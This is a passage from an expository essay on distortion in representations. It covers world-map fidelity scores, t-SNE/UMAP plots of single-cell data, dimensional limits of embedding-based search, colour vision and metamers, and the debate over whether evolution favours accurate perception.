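| Shape | 0 | 0.923 | 0.221 |
| Area | 4.203 | 0.288 | 0.096 |
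| Bending | 1.000 | 1.337 | 0.518 |
| Lopsidedness | 1.145 | 0.321 | 0.010 |
| Distance | 0.960 | 0.694 | 0.036 |
| Cuts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8.308 | 4.563 | 0.881 |

A user measures a distance between hemispheres by stretching a string over the disc's rim. The rim is the equator, and short distances along it are π/2 times too long compared with distances along a line from the pole. With a scale that balances these two errors, no distance is more than 22.2 per cent too long or too short, since 1.222 is π/2 times 0.778. Gott and colleagues show that no other disc of this kind has a smaller maximum error.

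The disc still obeys Gauss's theorem. Its faces are flat, and all of the sphere's curvature is concentrated at the rim. A cube's curvature is similarly concentrated at its corners. Three right angles meet at each corner, 90° short of a full turn, and the eight shortfalls add up to 720°, the total for a sphere. The shortfalls of two identical polygons joined back to back also add up to 720°, however many corners they have, and the shape approaches the disc as the number of corners grows.

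Matthew Edney criticises the score in *Perfecting the World Map?*, an essay on the website Mapping as Process. He mainly objects that Goldberg and Gott give all six errors equal weight without justifying it. He also says they never explain why distances and cuts belong in the score, and that bending and lopsidedness follow from the errors in shape and area.

Edney is wrong about cuts. Goldberg and Gott explain that a map sliced into many thin petals, like a sunflower, could have almost no error in shape, area, bending or lopsidedness, and would beat every sensible map if the score didn't penalize cuts. His point about bending and lopsidedness is only partly right. A contributor to *Goldberg, Gott, Vanderbei and Edney*, a 2021 thread on a map projection forum, replies that these two depend on how distortion changes from place to place, not on how large it is at each place. But Goldberg and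 Gott say the two are always equal on conformal maps, so the score does count one fault twice for maps like Mercator's.

Goldberg and Gott themselves call their weighting method "certainly not unique" and present it as an example. Edney's strongest objection concerns the disc, which scores zero for cuts only because its makers call the rim a fold. A cut around the whole equator would add 4 points under their own formula, giving the disc a total of 4.881, slightly worse than the Winkel Tripel. Whether the rim is a cut depends on the user. Someone measuring distances with a string loses nothing at the rim, but someone who wants to see all of Africa at once can't, because the equator divides it between the disc's two sides.

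If the rim doesn't count as a cut, the disc has a lower score than the Winkel Tripel on all six errors, so it is better whatever the weights. Mercator's map has no shape error, so neither of the others beats it on all six, and a user who cares enough about shape should prefer it to both. A single fidelity score therefore depends on how much each kind of question matters, much as rate-distortion theory depends on the choice of a distortion measure. The score is useful to people who would choose the same weights, but the six separate errors are more informative for everyone else.

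Edney goes further, arguing that geometrical accuracy matters to engineers and hikers but hardly at all in world maps, whose role is social and cultural. He says anyone who wants the best geometry should buy a globe. This seems too strong, because a child can learn something false about the Earth from a world map. On Mercator's map, as Princeton University's *Princeton astrophysicists re-imagine world map* (2021) points out, Antarctica looks bigger than all the other continents combined.

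### Thousands of dimensions on a page

The Earth's surface has two dimensions, like the page, but data on single cells can have many more. Biologists often measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, which makes the cell a point in a space with one dimension per gene. Cells of similar types tend to lie close together in this space. To look at the data, researchers usually draw the cells as dots on a plane, using programs called t-SNE and UMAP that are designed to keep neighbouring cells together.

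A flat plot can't always preserve the distances between data points. For example, three dots on a page can all be equally far from each other, but four can't. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight equidistant cells in data from mouse embryos. A flat plot has to distort the distances in every group of four or more.

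The problem gets worse as the number of points grows. Suppose we draw *n* dots, the closest two a distance *d* apart and the furthest two a distance *D* apart. Discs of radius *d*/2 around the dots don't overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius *D* + *d*/2 around any one of the dots. Comparing areas gives

*n*(*d*/2)² ≤ (*D* + *d*/2)², so *D*/*d* ≥ (√*n* − 1)/2.

If 10,000 points are all equally far apart in the data, the largest distance between two points in any flat drawing of them must be at least 49.5 times the smallest.

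The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about 1,842 dimensions are enough to keep the distances among any 10,000 points to within 20 per cent. Chari and Pachter give this figure as the minimum for 10,000 cells, which overstates the requirement, because a particular set of cells may need far fewer. Two dimensions are still very unlikely to be enough, so Chari and Pachter measured how much the plots distort real data.

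They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest in the plot. On average, more than 70 per cent of the cells on at least one of the two lists were on only one of them. At exactly 70 per cent, the lists share about 14 cells. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to each other, and the rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the data. Within groups of equidistant cells and groups of close neighbours, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times greater in the plots than in the data.

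Such distortions can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Biologists use these plots to judge methods for merging data from different experiments. A good method should mix cells of the same kind. Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge two sets of data on pancreas cells. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the plots one seemed to have worked and the other to have failed.

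To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots are, Chari and Pachter also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counter-productive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant test and got the same numbers, but rejected the conclusion. They argue that both measures in the test concern distances, while biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together. So they guessed each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the picture. The guess was right more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62 per cent for the elephant. The t-SNE and UMAP plots lost most of a cell's exact neighbours,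 as Chari and Pachter had found, but the new neighbours were usually of the same type.

This result could have been circular, because researchers had originally assigned the cell types by looking for clusters in the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

Lause and colleagues make the stronger argument about the elephant, because two pictures can distort distances equally badly while only one of them is useful for finding cell types. But their plots also separated cell types much more cleanly than the original data did, which they take as a sign that distances in the original data are not worth preserving. The extra separation may help someone find out which types exist, but it is an artefact for someone who wants to know how different two types are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion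 in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of these methods, along with developmental paths that don't exist.

The two sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend them only for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data.

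### How many answers fit into a vector space?

Many search engines also represent things as points in space, though with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two. One neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, and another turns the user's query into a vector of the same length. The engine multiplies each number in the query's vector by the corresponding number in the document's and adds the products to get a score. It then returns the *k* documents with the highest scores.

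If the vectors have too few dimensions, some sets of documents can never be the top results for any query. Suppose each vector has two numbers and length 1, so all the vectors lie on a circle, and documents closer to the query score higher. Four documents, A, B, C and D, lie around the circle in that order. A query midway between A and B returns those two, and other queries return B and C, C and D, or D and A. But no query returns just A and C, because B or D is always closer than one of them. If A and C are the only two documents about gardening, a search for gardening can't return both as its top two results, however good the networks are.

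Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit for any number of dimensions. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that each right document must outscore each wrong one by at least 2*γ*, where *γ* is a safety margin. Suppose there are *n* documents and that every set of *k* documents is the right answer to some query. Their proof runs as follows:

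1. Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, with queries *u* and *w*. Some document *x* is in *S* but not *T*, and some document *y* is in *T* but not *S*.
2. Query *u* scores *x* at least 2*γ* above *y*, and *w* scores *y* at least 2*γ* above *x*. Adding these gives (*u* − *w*)·(*x* − *y*) ≥ 4*γ*.
3. Since *x* and *y* have length 1, they are at most 2 apart. The product in step 2 can't exceed the distance between *u* and *w* times the distance between *x* and *y*, so *u* and *w* are at least 2*γ* apart.
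4. Balls of radius *γ* around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + *γ*.
5. In *d* dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the *d*th power of its radius. Comparing volumes gives

(*n* choose *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d*,

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of possible sets. This is the same argument as for the dots on a page, with balls instead of discs.

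For example, 100 documents form 4,950 pairs. With a margin of 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^*d*, which is 1,331 in three dimensions and 14,641 in four. Three dimensions are therefore too few, but the bound doesn't rule out four. Weller and colleagues calculate that at least 425 dimensions are necessary for a million documents if each answer contains 100 documents, and at least 3,296 if each contains 1,000. Engines that search the whole web typically use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, while the largest vectors in research have about 4,096.

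However, the bound rises slowly with the number of documents. For pairs, going from 100 documents to 100 billion raises it only from 4 to 21. In a reply, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) ask how search can work so well with so few dimensions. They prove that the number of dimensions the best possible vectors need grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

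The margin in score also matters a great deal. If any margin counts, however small, 2*k* dimensions are enough for any number of documents. This follows from a classical result on polytopes that *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes. For pairs, each document gets its own number *t* and the vector (*t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). A query can then single out the documents at *t*₁ and *t*₂ by giving each document the score −(*t* − *t*₁)²(*t* − *t*₂)², apart from a constant, which is zero for those two and negative for all the others. But if 1,000 documents are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, some wrong documents will be only four trillionths behind, and an engine that rounds its numbers to save space would lose that difference.

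### LIMIT and the replies to it

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are necessary in practice. They took vectors not derived from text and adjusted them directly until every pair of documents was the top result for some query. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until this procedure failed. With 100 documents, it needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. Extending the trend, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions could handle every pair among about 250 million documents.

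That estimate extends a curve far beyond the small cases tested. Also, failing to find suitable vectors doesn't mean that none exist, since four dimensions are always enough in principle for pairs. The experiment measures only what this training procedure can find.

Their other test, LIMIT, uses real text. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" The right answer to each query is two people from the same group of 46, which allows 1,035 possible pairs. The task is trivial for a human reader, but the best single-vector models had trouble finding even 20 per cent of the right documents among their top 100 results. BM25, a much older method that matches keywords, was nearly perfect, but it did badly when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms.

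Weller and colleagues' results on LIMIT suggest that something matters more than the number of dimensions. When they adjusted vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for all the pairs among the 46 people, but real models with thousands of dimensions still failed when those 46 documents were the only ones in the collection. Weller and colleagues present LIMIT as evidence that the number of dimensions limits these models, and models did do better with more dimensions.

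Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separate the two possible causes. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched, for each query, for a vector that would rank the right documents first. On LIMIT they always found one. They then trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model with 2,560 dimensions, to produce the query vectors itself. It got all 700 training queries right, but on 300 new queries it found only 6.8 per cent of the right documents, even though all of those documents had been answers in training. The results on most of 19 other collections were similar but less extreme.

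This shows that LIMIT's answers fit into the space, but not that the document vectors contain the information about who likes what. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so if we give documents random vectors and add any two to make a query, those two documents will score far above the rest, whatever they are about. Wikum and colleagues used the right answers to find their query vectors, so they would probably have found good ones for random document vectors too. Their test has the same weakness as the flexible alignment maps that matched algorithms to untrained networks.

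The number of dimensions can still limit performance on other tasks. In one of Wikum and colleagues' collections, a typical query has about 500 correct documents, and even the best query vectors they could find for Qwen3 retrieved only about three-quarters of them. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) reports experiments that removed dimensions at random from six text models. Removing half of them made the models less than 10 per cent worse on ordinary tasks, but performance fell quickly once about 90 per cent were gone.

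Some engines instead store a separate vector for each token of a document. They compare each token in the query with its closest match in the document and add up the scores, which makes it easy to check whether "apples" appears in somebody's list. After training on LIMIT, a model of this kind found 99.8 per cent of the right documents for new queries. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that the format itself can make the difference. They construct a family of search tasks for which single vectors must grow exponentially with the size of the task, while sets of vectors need to grow only polynomially. When they turned these tasks into a test with real text, single-vector models did poorly and improved little with training, but models with many vectors did better and improved substantially.

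## Perception: colour vision and the dispute over whether evolution favours accuracy

Eyes and brains, like maps, must fit objects with many dimensions into a medium with few. A mapmaker can choose which distortions to accept, but nobody planned which features eyes and brains would keep. Colour vision is a good place to start because the first step from object to vehicle is simple enough to write down.

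### Three numbers for a spectrum

The light that reaches the eye from a point in a scene is a mixture of wavelengths, and its *spectrum* is the amount of light at each one. People see wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so measuring the spectrum every 10 nanometres gives 31 numbers. In daylight the eye detects this light with three types of cone cell, called L, M and S because they are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths.

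A single cone can't tell a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, as *It's not easy seeing green* explains. A dim light that it absorbs well has the same effect as a bright light that it absorbs poorly. Each type of cone therefore supplies only one number, the amount of light it absorbs, which is a weighted sum of the 31 measurements. If *s* is the list of measurements and *A* is a table of the three cone types' sensitivities, the three responses are

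*c* = *As*.

Different spectra that produce the same three responses are *metamers*, and they look the same. To see how many there are, let *d* be a pattern of changes, positive at some wavelengths and negative at others, that cancels out for all three cone types. Then

*A*(*s* + *d*) = *As* + *Ad* = *As*.

The eye can't detect a change to a light's spectrum if the effects on each of the three cone types cancel out. If the spectrum is measured every 10 nanometres, giving 31 numbers, this puts three conditions on the change and leaves 28 independent patterns that the eye can't detect, alone or in combination. Measuring every 5 nanometres would give 61 numbers and 58 patterns. A pattern can be added to a real light only if no wavelength ends up with less than zero light.

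Colour screens depend on metamers. To show a lemon, a screen mixes red, green and blue light until it produces the same three cone responses as the lemon would, without reproducing the lemon's spectrum. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, trace the technique back to at least 1861, when James Clerk Maxwell superimposed red, green and blue images at the Royal Institution.

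### Surface colour under changing light

People usually want to know about surfaces, for example to tell whether a fruit is ripe, but the light from a surface changes with the lamp or the time of day. Colour vision corrects for much of this change. A simplified eye with two cone types, in a world with only short, medium and long wavelengths, is enough to show how the correction works and where it fails.

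Suppose the first cone type weights the short, medium and long wavelengths by 1, 2 and 1, and the second weights them by 0, 2 and 2. Card A reflects half the light at every wavelength. Card B reflects a quarter of the light at the short and long wavelengths and three-quarters at the medium one. One lamp gives 4 units of light at each wavelength. A redder lamp differs only in giving 8 units at the long wavelength.

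| Surface and lamp | Light from the surface | First cone type | Second cone type |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, even lamp | 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Card A, even lamp | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Card B, even lamp | 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| White paper, redder lamp | 4, 4, 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Card A, redder lamp | 2, 2, 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Card B, redder lamp | 1, 3, 2 | 9 | 10 |

A simple correction, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes von Kries, is to divide each cone type's response by its response to something white in the same scene. Card A then scores one half for both cone types under either lamp, so its apparent colour stays the same. Card B also scores one half for both under the even lamp, but 0.45 and 0.42 under the redder one. The cards therefore match under one lamp and differ under the other, just as two socks can match indoors but not outdoors.

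A better correction could not prevent this, because the two cards produce the same cone responses under the even lamp, and by the data-processing inequality no later stage of vision can recover the difference. In practice the problem is less common than one might expect from the 28 hidden dimensions, because most surfaces reflect similar amounts of light at neighbouring wavelengths.

### The circle of hues

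Wavelengths lie on a line from short to long, but hues form a circle. Violet and red come from opposite ends of the spectrum, yet they look more like each other than either looks like green. The purples lie between them on the circle, and no single wavelength produces them. Isaac Newton arranged the spectrum in a circle in his *Opticks* of 1704.

The colour circle arises because there are three cone types, L, M and S. Apart from brightness, a colour depends on each type's share of the total cone response. The shares add up to 1, so every colour is a point in a triangle whose corners represent a response from one cone type alone. Single wavelengths trace a curve through the triangle, and a mixture of two lights lies on the straight line between them. Mixtures of the two ends of the spectrum, which are the purples, therefore form a line that closes the curve into a loop around white. With only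 two cone types, one share would determine the other, so colours would lie on a line with two ends.

Someone who sees purple still learns something about the light, since a purple light has energy at both ends of the visible spectrum and little in the middle. But violet looks similar to red even though their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so the resemblance is an artefact for anyone who wants to know about wavelengths.

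### Olo

The triangle also contains points that no ordinary light can reach. The M cones' range of sensitivity lies between those of the L and S cones, which together cover it, so any light that stimulates M cones also stimulates at least one of the other types. The corner for M alone is therefore empty in normal vision. Fong and colleagues tried to reach it by aiming light at individual cones, and named its colour "olo".

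They first mapped one or two thousand cones in each subject's retina and identified each cone's type. During the experiment, an infrared scanner tracked the eye's small movements while a laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second to chosen cones. The subject saw a small square, 0.9 degrees wide, slightly to the side of where she was looking. It alternated with a second square, whose colour she could adjust until the two matched.

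Five people made 222 matches. To match olo with nearly pure wavelengths, which are the most saturated lights in normal vision, they had to add white to the olo square. The best matches were between 501 and 512 nanometres. If olo plus white equals a colour on the edge of the normal range, olo lies beyond that edge. They called olo "teal" or "green, a little blue", and always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearly pure light of the same hue.

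A control condition supports this result. When the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour. Subjects could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but with the misdirected pulses they could only guess.

Three of the five subjects were co-authors, although they didn't know which condition they were seeing. The square was sometimes uneven, and subjects were told to match whatever looked least like the laser's own colour, so the matches describe the best parts of the square. Fong and colleagues also estimate that only a third of the light that cones absorbed stayed in the targeted M cones, while two-thirds leaked into their neighbours. The colours subjects saw were outside the normal range, but this leak kept them short of the colour that stimulating only M cones would produce.

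A single green laser at 543 nanometres could look orange, yellow, green or blue-green in this apparatus, depending on which cones it hit. The visual system interprets every pattern of cone responses by the same rules, even one that no object could cause.

### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that internal representations need not resemble their objects, just as nothing in the brain turns green when a person sees a leaf. Instead, similarities among the representations should mirror similarities among the objects. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a flash of green light. They called this correspondence *second-order isomorphism*. It is a structure-preserving map in which the preserved relation is similarity.

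They tested the idea with the shapes of 15 US states. People ranked the 105 possible pairs by how similar the two shapes were, first from the states' names alone and then from their outlines. The two sets of rankings agreed closely, and both reflected visible properties such as whether a state's borders were straight or irregular. People's memories seem to have preserved the similarities between the shapes, whatever form those memories took.

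The experiment compares remembered shapes with seen ones, so it tests whether two internal representations agree. It can't show that what people see matches the world. Some subjects may also have relied on facts they could put into words, such as a state being nearly rectangular. Still, the method lets researchers compare representations in quite different media, and they now apply it to brains and neural networks.

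Similarity alone doesn't determine which representation goes with which object. If hues were spaced evenly around the hue circle, someone whose colour experiences were all rotated a third of the way round would make the same similarity judgements as everyone else. Real colours rule out many such rotations because they are less symmetrical. The strongest yellow, for example, is lighter than the strongest blue. Perceived similarity also doesn't always match physical similarity, since violet and red are neighbours on the hue circle but far apart in wavelength.

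### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Many vision scientists expect perception to be largely accurate because accurate perception helps animals survive. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. On his *interface theory of perception*, percepts are like icons on a computer screen. A blue, rectangular icon helps a user open or delete a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman thinks even space, time and physical objects belong to the interface.

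His team's main mathematical argument appears in Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. An animal chooses among several options, such as territories or foods, and each option produces a percept. The animal knows how likely each percept is in each state of the world, how common the states are, and how much each state adds to its fitness. The theorem compares two strategies:

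- *Truth*: for each percept, work out the single most probable state of the world, and choose the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- *Fitness-only*: for each percept, average the fitness of all the states that could have caused it, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the percept with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two percepts, which we can think of as smells.

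| Food | How common | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Multiplying how common each food is by its chance of producing smell 1 gives odds of 1 : 9 : 3 for A, B and C. The odds for smell 2 are 3 : 3 : 9. The Truth strategy takes smell 1 to be B and smell 2 to be C, so it chooses smell 1 because B is worth 4 and C only 3. The average fitness for smell 1 is (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5. The average for smell 2 is (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6, so Fitness-only chooses smell 2 and does better. Food A is rare but very valuable, and the Truth strategy ignores it because it is never the most probable food.

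The theorem says that if there are *n* possible percepts, then over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

In a large population, the dominant strategy drives the other to extinction. The bound is 50 per cent for five percepts and 98 per cent for 101.

Fitness-only picks the option with the highest expected fitness, so no other choice can have a higher one. It can fail to dominate only if both strategies pick the same option. In the preprint, Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways this can happen out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of options, which gives 2/(*n* − 1), and subtract this from 1.

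This count looks wrong, because *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* options. The bound would still hold if the two strategies chose independently and at random, since they would then agree with probability 1/*n*. But their choices aren't independent, because they use the same probabilities and the same fitness values. If each percept nearly always came from one particular state, the two strategies would almost always agree. The bound therefore depends on assuming that fitness can vary arbitrarily from one state to the next.

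A larger problem is that both strategies calculate the same probabilities from the same percepts, but Truth keeps only its best guess, while Fitness-only keeps the rest too. An animal that accurately represented the chances of all three foods and weighted them by their value would choose smell 2. Prakash and colleagues can reply that standard theories of vision do pick the most probable scene, and that people experience one scene at a time rather than a mix of possible scenes. So the theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but not against representing the world.

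### Percepts tuned to payoffs

Hoffman's team also ran simulations in which percepts could evolve. In one, robots collected cans from squares that each held 0 to 10. The payoff was highest for 5 cans and fell to nothing at 0 and 10. A robot could see each square only as red or green. After 500 generations, the robots saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and all other squares in the other. A robot could therefore tell from the colour whether a square was worth visiting, but not whether it held many cans or few.

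In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs a similar model and calculates the payoffs of different sets of percepts. An animal chooses among three resources by a cue that varies from 0 to 1, and it can sort the cue into four percepts. If the payoff always rises with the cue, the best percepts preserve the cue's order, as a thermometer preserves the order of temperatures. If the payoff peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving percepts earn 0.48 on average, while percepts that group equally good values from both sides of the peak earn 0.67.

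Hoffman thinks payoffs that peak in the middle are typical, because an animal can die of too much water as well as too little. Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, add that hardly any payoff functions preserve the structure of the world. For example, ten amounts of a resource can be paired with ten different payoffs in 3,628,800 ways, but the payoff steadily rises or falls with the amount in only two of them. To the objection that many payoff functions nearly preserve the world's structure, they reply that such functions also nearly preserve countless structures the world doesn't have.

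### Cohen on content

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that we can't call a percept inaccurate until we know what it represents about the world. A robot's green is often wrong if it means "many cans here", but right if it means "good payoff here". On the second reading, the two representations competing in the simulations are both accurate. Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) includes Hoffman's reply and a further exchange in the comments.

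Hoffman answers that judging accuracy doesn't require knowing the content. In logic, we can recognise a contradiction without knowing what its letters stand for, and engineers can correct errors in a message without understanding it. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives the same reply. But error correction only tests whether the message received matches the one sent, and a false message can be transmitted perfectly. Cohen adds that even information theory requires somebody to decide which differences count. Whether 4 cans and 5 cans are two values or one depends on whether we are measuring cans or payoffs, and the simulation doesn't settle which we should measure.

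Hoffman also argues that payoffs aren't objective features for perception to represent, since they would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen replies that his hand would also cease to exist if he did, yet he can see it.

Hoffman and Cohen also disagree about how much structure an accurate percept has to preserve. Hoffman requires a homomorphism between percepts and the world. Cohen says that defenders of accurate perception have in mind far less than a homomorphism that preserves all of the world's structure. His example is metamers, which are different spectra that look the same colour. Colour vision doesn't distinguish them, but few people would conclude that it misrepresents the colours of things. Hoffman's side replies that the mathematics assumes very little structure in the world, so metamers and limited resolution are not a problem for it.

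Cohen is right that accuracy depends on the key. The robots' colours are faithful about whether a square is worth visiting, but not about how many cans are there. Hoffman's worry remains, however, because if evolution gave us only percepts of the first kind, we would know what things are worth to us but little about the things themselves. Whether it did depends on how many questions an animal needs to answer using its percepts.

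Several commenters also objected that Hoffman relies on facts about organisms and genes, which are part of the interface under his own theory. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that the argument needs only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which does not require that DNA or organisms exist. This removes the direct contradiction but does not make clear why a world we know so little about should follow that process.

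### Animals that do more than choose

In the simulations, an animal only chooses among options. The psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015 that real animals also have to correct their own condition. If too little salt and too much salt produce the same percept because they are equally harmful, the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to eat salt or drink water. To know which way to adjust, it needs a percept that rises steadily with the amount of salt, and a separate preference for a middle amount.

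Anderson's objection depends on whether the animal can act to change its state during its lifetime. For a creature that only accepts or rejects what it meets, percepts of good and bad may be enough. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, notes that Anderson offered no formal model.

Martínez does provide one for a related case, inspired by bark beetles that choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, the payoff peaks at a smell strength of 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light trees, which are equally common. The beetle perceives bark colour separately from smell. If its percepts of smell follow the payoff on light trees alone, it gets an average payoff of only 0.40, because those percepts are nearly useless on dark trees. Percepts designed to follow both payoffs at once raise the average to 0.44. Percepts that preserve the order of the smells raise it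 to 0.66, because the beetle can then prefer the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones.

The order-preserving percepts win once the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart, which is one standard deviation of the payoff curves. When the peaks nearly coincide, smell alone determines how good a tree is, and percepts tuned to payoffs win again. So which percepts win depends on whether a single cue determines the payoff. Martínez found the best percepts by numerical search, which can miss better ones, but it would take a fairly large error to reverse a lead of 50 per cent.

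### Many goals and one perceptual system

In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague saw "no principled reason" why serving more goals should make an animal's perception more accurate, but they left the question open until somebody built detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) addressed the question in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, using simulations like those of Hoffman's team.

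Berke and colleagues simulate agents that sort 11 amounts of a resource into two colours. They call a sorting "veridical" if all the amounts in one colour are smaller than all those in the other. Only about 1 per cent of possible sortings are veridical. Each simulation has 1,000 agents, which make 100 choices per generation, and runs for at least 500 generations. For every choice, the agent knows its current goal and picks the better colour for that goal, but its sorting can't change with the goal. Berke and colleagues exclude payoff functions that only rise or only fall with the amount, because these would make veridical sortings win trivially.

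With one goal, veridical sortings ended up most common in 8 per cent of simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. With five goals the figure was 12 per cent, with 200 it was more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97 per cent. Differences between goals matter as well as their number, so animals don't need thousands of goals for veridical sortings to become most common. With only two goals whose payoff curves barely overlapped, veridical sortings ended up most common in every simulation. The figure was 91 per cent when the curves overlapped by about a half, and only about 10 per cent when they were almost identical.

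Berke and colleagues illustrate the reason with an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and finds its food in fresh ones. If the frog perceives fresh and very salty pools as the same, it can still choose where to lay its eggs but will struggle to find food.

Hoffman could avoid this result if the frog's percepts changed with its goal, so that pools looked one way when the frog was hungry and another when it was ready to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues reply that human perception doesn't seem to work like this. People who know that two lines are equally long still see one as longer in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Some experiments had suggested that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when researchers gave the subjects another explanation for the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about whether goals can change what people see,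 and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the answer.

The result also requires similar amounts to have similar payoffs. If payoffs jumped at random from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no kind of sorting to win. Almost all of the 3,628,800 pairings in the earlier example jump about like this. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* counts them all equally, which gives most of the weight to worlds in which perceiving the amount of anything would be useless. It argues that any other weighting would need a justification from the logic of natural selection. The fact that animals have senses seems a good enough justification, since senses would hardly have evolved in such a world.

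The winning agents in Berke and colleagues' study see 5 or 6 amounts as red and the rest as green. This preserves the order of the amounts but loses most of the differences between them, so the researchers' conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is" goes too far.

Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. They argue that Hoffman's model neglects changes in the environment, and that animals with at least partly accurate vision do better when the model includes them.

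### Which distinctions survive

Dalla Riva replaces the simulations with a theorem. An animal has one fixed way of assigning percepts to states of the world, and it faces tasks drawn at random from some distribution. In each task it has to estimate the payoff of the current state from the percept, and its loss is the squared error. The *task distance* between two states *w* and *v* is the average squared difference between their payoffs,

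*σ*²(*w*, *v*) = average of (*f*(*w*) − *f*(*v*))² over tasks *f*.

According to the theorem, an animal can avoid all loss if and only if any two states that share a percept have a task distance of zero. It can merge states that never differ in payoff, but merging any others causes some loss. Dalla Riva calls percepts that meet this condition *ecologically veridical*.

Suppose the frog encounters three equally common kinds of pool and has two equally common tasks. Laying eggs has a payoff of 0 in fresh water, 1 in moderately salty water and 0 in very salty water. Feeding has payoffs of 1, 0 and 0 in the same order. If laying eggs is the only task, the frog loses nothing by merging fresh and very salty pools, and the result is Hoffman's interface. Once it also has to feed, the task distance between these pools is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If the frog still merges them, its best estimate of the feeding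 payoff is ½ for both, which gives a squared error of ¼. This error occurs in two-thirds of pools and half of tasks, so the average loss is 1/12.

Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions an animal needs but never reduce it. Dalla Riva also shows that, in his model of selection and mutation, a population moves towards the best percepts that mutation can reach.

If an animal has too few percepts to distinguish all the states that matter, it has to merge some of them, and the best choice is the one with the smallest total loss. That choice need not preserve the order of the states. With only two percepts, the frog loses 1/12 by merging fresh pools with very salty ones, and also 1/12 by merging the two salty kinds. Selection would not favour the second option over the first, although only the second keeps the pools in order of saltiness.

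As in Berke and colleagues' simulations, the main assumption is that percepts stay fixed while tasks change. But Berke and colleagues counted percepts as veridical if they preserved order, whereas Dalla Riva requires only that different states produce different percepts, no matter which percept goes with which state. If a single task gave every state a different payoff, percepts that tracked only payoff would count as fully veridical. The theorem therefore explains why distinctions survive, but not why similar things should look similar, as second-order isomorphism requires.

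The theorem is compatible with two explanations of metamers in human colour vision. Perhaps no task that mattered to our ancestors required telling those spectra apart, or perhaps some did, but the burden of a fourth type of cone would have outweighed its benefit. Dalla Riva's model can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes a fixed number of available percepts.

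## Scientific models: deliberate distortion and the effects of the grid

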